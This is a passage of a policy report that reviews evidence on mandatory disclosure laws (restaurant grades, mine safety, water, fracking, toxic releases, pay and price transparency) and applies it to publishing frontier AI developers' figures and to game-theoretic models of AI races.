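In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. The outbreak seems a better explanation, since illness began to fall years before the grades were introduced and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign that the grades affected nearby counties.

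The grades may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and in the working-paper version of their study Ho and colleagues concede that better methods would miss even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out lenient inspectors as the reason scores rose, so higher scores are now much weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but either cleaner kitchens or lenient inspectors could explain the rise.

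The evidence that customers care about hygiene is stronger. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores beside restaurant listings. Customers' purchase intentions fell by 12 per cent at restaurants with low scores, and by a further 9 per cent when Yelp displayed a warning. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive a second one.

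### Mine safety in company reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded in the same act that led to the conflict-minerals rule, requiring companies that report to the SEC to include their mines' safety citations in annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must tell investors within four business days.

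The federal mining regulator had already been publishing all this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, though its website ranked only 54,506th among American sites. The law therefore offers a rare chance to measure the effect of bringing information that was already public to new readers.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016, a draft of their 2017 article) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other American mines. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent more at the registered companies' mines than at the others, and injuries fell by 13 per cent more. But coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

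The main doubt is whether the disaster, rather than the disclosure, made these companies more careful, since public anger might have fallen hardest on well-known companies with shareholders. Christensen and colleagues answer this well by pointing to two accidents in 2006 that led to an earlier safety law for every mine. The two groups of mines did not respond differently afterwards. They had also followed similar trends throughout the decade before the disclosure rule.

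It is less clear why managers responded. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent after a company reported an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, found no market reaction to the periodic disclosures. Both findings could be right, because a quarterly report mostly repeats what attentive investors already know. Managers may also dislike signing a report that lists their own violations, regardless of the share price.

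### Drinking water and fracking

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to send or offer their customers an annual report listing contaminants and any breaches of legal limits. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, covers 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. In their summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they report that mailing the reports cut violations at large suppliers by 30 to 44 per cent, and serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

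Customers could hardly have caused this by switching suppliers, since almost every water supplier is a local monopoly. Bennear and Olmstead thought suppliers feared a political reaction. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because the suppliers already had to send the same data to the state.

A national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), pointed the other way. It found that violations fell by about a third and stayed lower for at least four years. The fall came mainly from requiring suppliers to produce a report, and there was weaker evidence that posting it added anything. The effect did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, although one might expect it to if angry voters had caused it. Baker and colleagues now think it most likely that suppliers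 learned from producing the reports and improved their processes, though they could not test this.

These studies count recorded violations, not sick people, and a supplier can avoid some violations without cleaning its water. For large suppliers, the rule on coliform bacteria was that no more than 5 per cent of a month's samples could test positive. A supplier with 3 positives among 40 samples broke the rule, at 7.5 per cent. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, it had 3 positives in 60, or exactly 5 per cent, and complied. *Sampling out*, a 2009 paper by Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe, found that suppliers in Massachusetts did take extra samples for this purpose. If the annual reports encouraged them to do it more, part of the recorded improvement did not come from cleaner water.

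Research on fracking avoids this problem because it uses measurements from rivers. Fracking pumps water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas, and produces very salty wastewater. From 2010, American states began requiring operators to disclose what they pumped into each well. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2024), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, tracked salts typical of fracking and found that their effect on rivers and streams fell by 9 to 14 per cent. Another version of the paper puts the fall at 9 to 17 per cent.

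Operators also spilled wastewater less often, and the amount of fracking did not fall significantly, so the improvement came mostly from more careful work. According to a 2025 summary of the study, the improvement was greatest where local media and activists were strongest, which suggests that public pressure played a large part. The study's main weakness is that states chose when to require disclosure. Lawmakers who were worried enough to require it may have had operators watched more closely in other ways at the same time.

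### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known American disclosure law on pollution relies on figures that factories supply themselves. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories with at least ten employees must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land every year, if they handle more than a set amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the results for each factory. Reported releases of the chemicals originally listed fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

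Some companies reacted to the publicity. When the first reports were due in 1988, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. James Hamilton found in 1995 that publicly traded companies in the inventory had lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first released the figures. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed that the companies whose share prices had fallen the most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

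Nobody can say how much of the overall fall the inventory caused. It applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of factories without it to compare against. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a separate voluntary programme that asked companies to cut the amounts of 17 chemicals they released or sent elsewhere as waste.

The figures are open to doubt because factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Suppose a factory uses 10 million pounds of a solvent, assumes that 0.5 per cent evaporates, and reports 50,000 pounds. If its engineers decide that 0.3 per cent is a better assumption, it reports 30,000 pounds, 40 per cent less, though its actual releases have not changed. A factory can also stop reporting a chemical once its use falls below the threshold, even if it still releases some. And because the inventory counts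 releases by weight, a factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 100 pounds of a potent poison would appear to have improved by 90 per cent.

In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that factories had reported. The comparison is not conclusive, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from factories too small to have to report.

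Their other test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 per cent of the figures should begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The monitors' readings followed the expected pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. Either rough estimates or lies could produce this mismatch. Either way, part of the celebrated fall in reported emissions was probably not real, and the inventory's data cannot show how large that part was.

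### The case against disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that mandatory disclosure in general had been a "spectacular failure". They were writing mainly about documents meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. For disclosure to work, legislators have to pick the right facts, firms have to present them clearly, and people have to read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider believe that at least one of these steps usually fails. Many people do not want to study the decision, and those who do would soon have too much to read, since each new law adds another document. They think legislators keep passing such laws because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone.

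One reply is that disclosures should be simpler. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once described the Los Angeles grades as an "emblem of simplification", but by 2014 they doubted the "sensational" fall in illness, and the 2019 reanalysis supported their doubts. Ryan Bubb, reviewing their book in 2015, answered that the best design for disclosure was still an open question. His point is fair, but it does not show that a good design exists.

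In 2014, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman acknowledged that there was little evidence for most disclosure policies, but they also found that disclosure often changes the firms that have to disclose, even when it has little effect on the people who receive the information. The drinking-water results fit this well, since suppliers improved although their customers could do almost nothing. In mining, the new readers included professional fund managers, who are paid to read such reports.

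Disclosure does not always change firms' behaviour for the better. Ho and colleagues cite research that found report cards for heart surgery left people worse off overall because of how hospitals chose their patients. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest people. Leslie warned, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), that health insurers might also change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria did not suit them.

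### What the successes share

The table compares who produced each figure with who could act on it.

| Law | Figure | Who produced it | Who could act | Evidence of greater safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety reports | Citations and danger orders | Federal inspectors | Investors and managers | Good |
| Drinking-water reports | Breaches of legal limits | Suppliers, reporting to the state | Suppliers, and perhaps voters | Fairly good |
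| Fracking disclosure | Contents of each well | Operators, though others could test rivers | Campaigners and local media | Fairly good |
| Restaurant grades | A, B or C | County inspectors | Diners | Weak for illness |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds released | Factories, often by estimate | Investors and neighbours | Uncertain |

A simple measure helps most when readers know what counts as bad. An investor does not need to understand mining to know that an inspector's finding of imminent danger is bad, and a breach of a legal limit on bacteria needs little explanation. Fracking is a partial exception. A list of chemicals is not simple, but local campaigners had the time and motivation to work through it.

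Outside inspection makes it harder to improve the figures without improving safety. Federal inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. Water suppliers collected their own samples and some gamed the rule, so the evidence there is less certain. Factories estimated their own releases, and nobody knows how much those actually fell.

Someone must also be able to act on the figure, but it need not be the public. Funds could sell shares in a mining company, and a water supplier could fix its own treatment plant. Restaurant grades met all of these conditions but have no proven effect on illness, so meeting the conditions does not guarantee that disclosure improves safety.

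Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly at present. The state laws set no limit on how often a model may fail a safety test, so a reader would not know whether a 3 per cent failure rate was good or bad. Illinois will require an auditor, the nearest equivalent to a mine inspector, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It would also be much harder to find out whether disclosure had worked. Researchers could detect a 13 per cent fall in mining injuries because miners are hurt often enough to count. They could not do the same for a catastrophe that might happen once in decades, or never, so they would have to rely on smaller incidents, which developers mostly detect and report themselves.

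## How does disclosure to competitors differ from disclosure by an employer to workers?

The laws on mines, water and restaurants relied mainly on investors, neighbours and customers to pressure firms. Rivals would also read an AI developer's figures, and they have no particular interest in making the developer safer. The table compares these rivals with workers who read their employer's pay figures.

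| | Worker reading an employer's figure | Rival reading a firm's figure |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader wants | Better pay | Higher profits, or a lead over the firm |
| What the reader can do | Bargain, apply elsewhere or leave | Copy, match, undercut or speed up |
| Whether the reader learns the truth | Usually, at least in part, from the job offer | Often never |
| How the firm is tempted to misstate | Mostly downwards, to limit pay demands | Up or down, depending on the reaction it wants |
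| What happens when every firm discloses | Workers compare employers, who compete harder for them | Each firm can track the others and respond, so competition may weaken or intensify |

It is harder to predict whether a company would overstate or understate its figures when the readers are rivals rather than workers. A seller that wants to keep prices high would like rivals to think it charges more than it does, so that they don't change their own prices. A company in a technological race might want to look weak so that rivals relax, or strong so that they give up.

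### Pay among colleagues

Cullen, an economist at Harvard Business School, separates three kinds of pay information in *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (2023): what colleagues in similar jobs earn, what people at other ranks earn, and what other firms pay. Most pay transparency laws deal with the first kind, because legislators want to stop employers from paying people unequally for the same work. These laws have often narrowed pay gaps but have also tended to lower average pay.

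Suppose ten people do the same job, and each person's work is worth $100,000 a year to their employer. Nine earn $60,000, and the tenth asks for $80,000. If pay is secret, the employer can agree and still make $20,000 from her work. If the others can see her pay, they will ask for $80,000 too, which would cost the employer another $180,000 a year. So the employer refuses, and she has good reason to believe it won't change its mind.

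In the extreme case, every worker sees every wage immediately, and the employer in effect sets a single wage w for everyone. Suppose the work is worth v and the value of workers' alternatives varies evenly from zero to v. A share w/v of them will accept the job, so

profit per potential worker = (v − w) × w/v

This is highest when w is half of v. For work worth $100,000, the employer would pay $50,000, whereas under secrecy it would accept any request up to $100,000.

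The real effect is much smaller. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021) studied American state laws that protect workers who ask about their colleagues' pay. Wages fell by about 2 per cent overall, and by less where workers had little individual bargaining power, for example because a union negotiated for them.

Cullen describes a similar result in Denmark, where firms with more than 35 employees had to give employees pay statistics by sex and occupation. Average pay at firms just above that size fell by 2.8 per cent relative to firms just below it. A year later, sales per employee were 2.7 per cent lower. People may have worked less hard because they discovered that colleagues earned more, or because their raises were smaller.

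Information about the pay of higher ranks can have the opposite effect on effort. Employees at a large bank underestimated their bosses' pay by 14 per cent on average. They worked 1.5 per cent longer hours for every 10 per cent by which they raised this estimate, presumably because promotion looked more valuable. In Sierra Leone's health ministry, news that promotion brought bigger raises increased effort where staff thought promotion depended on merit and reduced it elsewhere.

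### One law with two kinds of reader

Laws requiring pay ranges in job advertisements let workers see what other firms pay. Slovakia introduced one in 2018, and people hired afterwards earned about 3 per cent more than those hired before. But rival employers read these advertisements too. When Cullen and two colleagues surveyed American employers, more than half were interested in the ranges that similar employers posted, and about a third said they would use them to set their own. American competition law forbids employers to discuss salaries directly with competitors, yet Colorado's law requires them to publish pay ranges where competitors can see them.

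When pay rises after such a law, it is therefore hard to know whether workers or employers caused the rise. *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) avoided this problem by studying information that only employers received. The largest American payroll company gave some clients a tool for looking up median pay by job title. The study compared 586 firms that gained access with 1,419 similar firms that did not.

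Before the firms had the tool, their pay for new hires in the jobs they later looked up differed from the market median by an average of 19.8 per cent. Afterwards the average difference was 14.9 per cent, because firms moved their pay towards the median from both above and below. Average pay across these jobs did not change significantly. In low-skilled jobs, such as receptionist, it rose by 5.0 or 6.7 per cent, depending on the comparison group.

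Auction theory gives two reasons why wages might rise when employers can see what their rivals pay. First, an employer that knows what others offer has less hope of hiring somebody cheaply. Second, it can learn from their offers how good a candidate is. Suppose three employers estimate that a candidate's work is worth $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000, and the true value is $100,000. If each offers its own estimate, the third hires her and loses $20,000. Employers who fear this mistake offer less than their estimates, but they can be less cautious once they see what others would pay.

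The benchmark results are encouraging for workers, but they come from a market with many employers, and the tool did not reveal what any particular firm paid. Cullen and colleagues also built a model in which average pay rises once every firm can see the benchmark. The model assumes that no firm has the power to hold wages down, so it cannot show what would happen if four or five large employers could see each other's exact pay.

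### Concrete prices in Denmark

Danish suppliers of ready-mixed concrete posted official prices but gave individual customers secret discounts, which averaged 25 to 31 per cent. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants run by a few large firms and publish what each plant really charged for two grades of concrete. It hoped builders would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers.

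*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 or 2 per cent. The clearest evidence comes from Aarhus, where the plants whose prices were published supplied nearly the whole local market. Prices there rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April 1994, when the authority released its first figures, and July. Four plants whose prices had differed from the average by up to 30 per cent came to within about 2 to 4 per cent of it.

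The likely explanation is that secret discounts had kept prices down. Suppose two suppliers each sell 100 loads a month at a profit of 200 kroner per load. If one secretly offers its rival's customers 50 kroner off and wins 20 extra loads, it earns another 3,000 kroner. But if the rival can see the discount, it will cut its own prices by 50 kroner to win the customers back. The first supplier then has to give all its customers the same discount to keep them, so it sells 100 loads at a profit of 150 kroner each and earns 5,000 kroner a month less than before. Knowing this, neither supplier offers a discount that the other can see.

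Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. But they had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing, so they could not compare the rise with what would have happened without publication. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

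Suppliers would have struggled to exchange this information on their own, even if the law had allowed it, because a supplier that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association. The authority checked invoices, so rivals could trust its figures. An auditor who made AI developers' figures more reliable for the public would also make them more useful to rivals.

### Petrol prices in Chile

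Publishing sellers' prices harmed customers in the concrete case, but Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, found that the effect depends on who uses the figures. In 2012 Chile began making petrol stations post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The rule took effect in different regions in different months, so Luco could compare stations already covered with those not yet covered.

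Margins rose by 9 per cent on average. They rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for prices on a smartphone app. These areas were also richer, so the policy may have hurt poorer drivers most. Luco's explanation is that stations can use the website to check one another's prices, but a station that raises its price loses business if enough drivers are checking too.

Other price disclosures have helped customers. On Italian motorways, signs showing the prices at nearby stations reduced margins by 20 per cent. In Israel, supermarket prices fell several months after shops had to publish them online. In Perth, Australia, however, petrol stations took twelve years to learn how to coordinate their prices through a similar system, so an early study might have missed the harm.

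Taking information away from one rival does not necessarily restore competition either. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement cut one of them off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened, apparently because a firm that cannot see its rivals' prices can more credibly commit to its own.

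The frontier AI market resembles the Chilean towns where few drivers searched for prices. Each large developer could assign analysts to its rivals' figures, while most customers would never look at them. Publication might therefore change how developers treat each other long before it changes what customers buy.

### Why competition law distrusts recent, firm-specific data

Firms compete partly because they do not know what their rivals will do next. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that EU law therefore forbids competitors from exchanging information that reduces this uncertainty enough to restrict competition. The ban can apply even if the firms never agree on a price.

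Sharing recent data with competitors raises more concern because the data help a firm predict its rivals' next moves. Old data rarely do, but what counts as old depends on the industry. A figure may count as old once it is several times older than the usual contract or pricing cycle. Since Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, a figure for its orders could reveal its plans for a year or more after publication.

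Firm-specific data let companies see which rival has cut its price and retaliate against it. An industry total usually hides which firm it was, but it hides less when there are few firms. If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own number to learn the other's. With five developers, each learns only the sum of the other four numbers. The EU warns that even combined figures can help firms coordinate in a small, stable industry.

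The EU treats prices, costs, capacity, production and strategy as sensitive, but usually not general technical or regulatory matters. Sharing sensitive information can be unlawful even when it is done publicly, and EU officials are investigating companies that revealed their commercial strategies in press releases and calls with investors. An AI developer that published a figure because the law required it would probably be safe, since information made public for legitimate reasons is not usually sensitive. But it could still get into legal trouble if it privately gave rivals a more detailed version or added a comment about how it would like them to respond.

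American rules are less settled. The authorities withdrew a "safety zone" for sharing salary benchmarks in 2023 and later withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for views on new guidance, including on information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) says that lax rules may help firms collude, while strict ones may discourage useful cooperation.

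A disclosure law can do economic harm even if nobody breaks competition law, as the Danish authority found when it published the prices of concrete.

### Compute spending

Compute spending is the AI figure most like a concrete price. A rival wants to know how large a developer's next model will be and how much the rival must spend to keep up, so that it can order more chips or, if nobody else is expanding, save its money. The rival might check a yearly total against audited accounts, but it will probably never see how the developer divided its chips between research and customers. The developer might understate its spending to conceal a large training run, or overstate it to persuade rivals that they cannot catch up.

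If every developer published its spending daily, each could respond to the others within days. A sudden increase by one developer might also convince its rivals that it had found a method worth spending on, just as employers learn about a candidate from each other's offers. The rivals could then spend more too. If spending stayed flat, developers could see that nobody was adding capacity, so they could keep their prices high.

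However, weaker competition could have a benefit in AI that it did not have in concrete, where builders just paid more. AI developers under less pressure might take longer to test their models. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how a company behaves when it learns that it is ahead or behind. Still, letting rivals see each other's recent spending seems more likely to harm the public than to help it. A regulator could receive the figures daily and publish them after a long delay, which would preserve much of their value for oversight.

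### A dangerous-capability score

When a developer discloses a model's score on hacking tasks, a rival can copy the tests and safeguards that the developer reports, or treat the score as a target, because a model that is good at hacking is usually good at programming too. The rival can check the score more easily than it can check compute spending, since it can test a public model itself. But it cannot easily test a version without safeguards, or one that the developer keeps for internal use.

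A low score on hacking tasks may spare a developer from adding safeguards, but a developer that sells security tools may prefer a high one. Simultaneous disclosure helps to expose understated scores. If five developers have models of similar programming ability and four report that their models complete about 60 per cent of the tasks, readers will have reason to question the fifth developer's report of 10 per cent.

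The studies of concrete and petrol are a poor guide here because they concern prices. Builders are worse off when a supplier matches a rival's higher price, but the public is safer when a developer matches a rival's better safeguards. Letting rivals see a capability score probably does more good than harm if the developer also publishes how well its safeguards work and leaves out the methods that produced the most dangerous results. A high score published alone is more likely to encourage rivals to catch up.

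### An incident count

A rival mainly wants to know what went wrong in an incident and whether the same thing could happen to its own models. It can fix a similar weakness, or use the developer's bad record to win customers. It may learn of an incident from the victim, as happened with the Hugging Face attack, but it will never hear about many others. The developer is nearly always tempted to report too few incidents, because almost every reader thinks worse of a company with a high count.

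Voluntary disclosure puts the first company to try it at a disadvantage, since rivals that report nothing would look safer. If every developer has to report, an honest one suffers less by comparison. The main danger of disclosure to competitors is complacency. A company that had 30 incidents and learns that its rivals each had about 40 may decide that its monitoring is good enough.

Even so, the public benefits more clearly when rivals learn about incidents than when they learn the other two figures, particularly if they learn how each incident happened as well as the total. Competition law is also less of an obstacle. The law firm Pillsbury notes that American authorities have suggested that exchanging technical information about cyber threats is "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". A description of how an agent escaped its restrictions is similar.

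### Staff and recruits

An AI developer's published figures would reach its employees and the people it wants to hire, as well as its competitors. Suppose a safety researcher has offers from two companies, and one reports giving 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research while the other reports 1 per cent. She can choose the first, or ask the second to guarantee her a number of chip-hours before she accepts. Once she starts work, she will find out how much computing power her team gets, and she can leave if the published figure was misleading. A competitor may never find out, so a developer that depends on scarce researchers has more to lose from misleading recruits than from misleading competitors.

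Existing staff could also use the figures to bargain, but the research on colleagues' pay suggests this might backfire. If a company publishes how much computing power each team gets, a team with 2 per cent may demand the 10 per cent that another receives. The company might then refuse large allocations to every team, including its safety researchers, to avoid repeating the argument with each one. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with computing power. A company could avoid much of the problem by publishing one total for safety research instead of a figure for each team.

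## Would knowing rivals' figures make an AI race safer?

Seeing rivals' figures can change how companies behave. Concrete suppliers, for example, charged their customers more when they could see each other's prices. AI developers that can see each other's progress might cut corners on safety to stay ahead, or might find it easier to slow down together. Nobody has data on a real race of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, whose results conflict.

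### A race between speed and caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

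A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

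s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, so its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. If the teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance. If they are friendlier (e = 0.2), a lead of 0.1 leaves a 50 per cent chance.

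To find out what information does, Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know less. They drew each capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
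| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because each thinks it has an even chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil a victory it may get anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take large risks if they are close. Races in which one team is far ahead cannot make up for this, because the leader's safety has an upper limit.

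AI developers already know a good deal about their own models, so a disclosure law would move them from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. In the table, this change raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent for the bitter rivals but lowers it from 78 to 67 per cent for the milder ones. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. They also warn that secrecy can hinder trust, and therefore agreements, between teams.

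### When a small lead does not decide the race

Later models mostly keep the idea that competition makes developers less careful, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats as familiar. The effect of information is more disputed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, luck matters too:

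chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function, d is a state's advantage in score, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the Δ/e that Armstrong and colleagues found.

When states reveal their capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the weaker one can't catch up by taking risks and the stronger one needn't hurry. If they turn out to be close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. But when luck plays a large part, cutting back only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Revealing capabilities is therefore usually safer than keeping them private, unless the race is highly decisive, with luck playing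 little part.

In a simulation with strong enmity (e = 0.9), public information became the more dangerous kind when m reached about 6. At that value, a developer with an advantage of 0.1 wins about two races in three, and one with an advantage of 0.5 wins 95 per cent of them. A race can therefore be "highly decisive" even if a developer with a small lead often loses, and a real race could plausibly fall above or below the threshold.

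Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable figures might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the United States reliable evidence that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and it made the Americans hurry. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it.

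Public information looks best early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and worst near the end. This is a problem for AI because, if models start to do most AI research, a small lead could grow very quickly and make the race much more decisive. A disclosure rule that made developers safer today might then make them more reckless, just when the models were most dangerous. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any single theoretical model, including theirs.

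They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner, for example by testing an unfinished system. Risk rose whatever the states knew about each other, because each state's precautions slowed only that state, while the others shared the benefit.

### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models of an AI race, teams choose their safety level once. Real developers can change course every month, and they may want to know whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman and others supported the idea, but each company has reason to fear that its rivals would not slow down.

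Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They avoid this risk if they both develop at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

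A firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, after a delay L. If the rival races in secret, it gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before anyone can respond, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half, a firm that races unseen for 12 months gains a lead equal to six months of work at full speed. If its rival finds out after two months, the lead is only one month.

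When the risk of disaster is low, no firm will keep to a slower pace, however short the delay before rivals disclose their internal models. When the risk is high, firms can keep to it however long the delay. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough, so rules requiring earlier disclosure could make the difference. Developers might then give up secret bursts of research, much as Danish concrete suppliers gave up secret discounts. But even with quick disclosure they may still race, because a firm whose rival is racing may do best to race too.

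An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Faster news of a stop encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the downside of waiting for confirmation. At intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that was otherwise possible, and only much faster detection makes it possible again. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes.

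Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the paper as support for sharing information about AI development and building tools to verify it, which he compares to the control of nuclear weapons (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). The comparison is reasonable, but the paper supports fast, reliable verification more than partial transparency.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

A developer may find evidence that the next generation of models will be dangerous, which is more urgent than information about its rivals' capabilities. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two laboratories that each receive private warnings and decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other. Both may wait for extremely strong evidence before acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning can fail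 to make them act together.

Rivals may also suspect that a warning is a trick to slow them down. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of serious danger and will pause if the chance exceeds 50 per cent. If its rival would issue a warning only when the danger was real, a warning would settle the matter. Now suppose the rival would also issue one in a third of the cases where there was no danger. Out of 100 cases, there would be 10 true warnings and 30 false ones, so a warning would raise the chance of danger to only 25 per cent. The laboratory would carry on, even if this warning was true. (These numbers are invented.)

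Showing only the most alarming results to make a warning sound more serious can undermine trust in the evidence. A warning is most credible when a rival could nearly verify it for itself. Making that possible is hard because the details a rival needs to confirm a dangerous capability may also help it develop one.

An accident everyone could see would avoid the problem of trust, but it might not end the race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster would change little unless it also changed what developers stood to gain or lose, for instance through new liability laws. It could even speed up the race.

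### Rivals who raise the alarm

*Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, the forum post discussed earlier, relies on rivals to watch each other's spending and raise the alarm when it jumps. The post assumes that no laboratory will voluntarily stop just before building human-level AI. The alarm is meant to slow the leader's acceleration so that competitors can catch up.

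In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race becomes more dangerous as rivals catch up. If bitter rivals reduced a lead from 0.8 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 90 per cent. By making the race closer, the proposal would therefore increase the risk of disaster while reducing the risk that worries the post's author more, that one company gains permanent power over everyone else.

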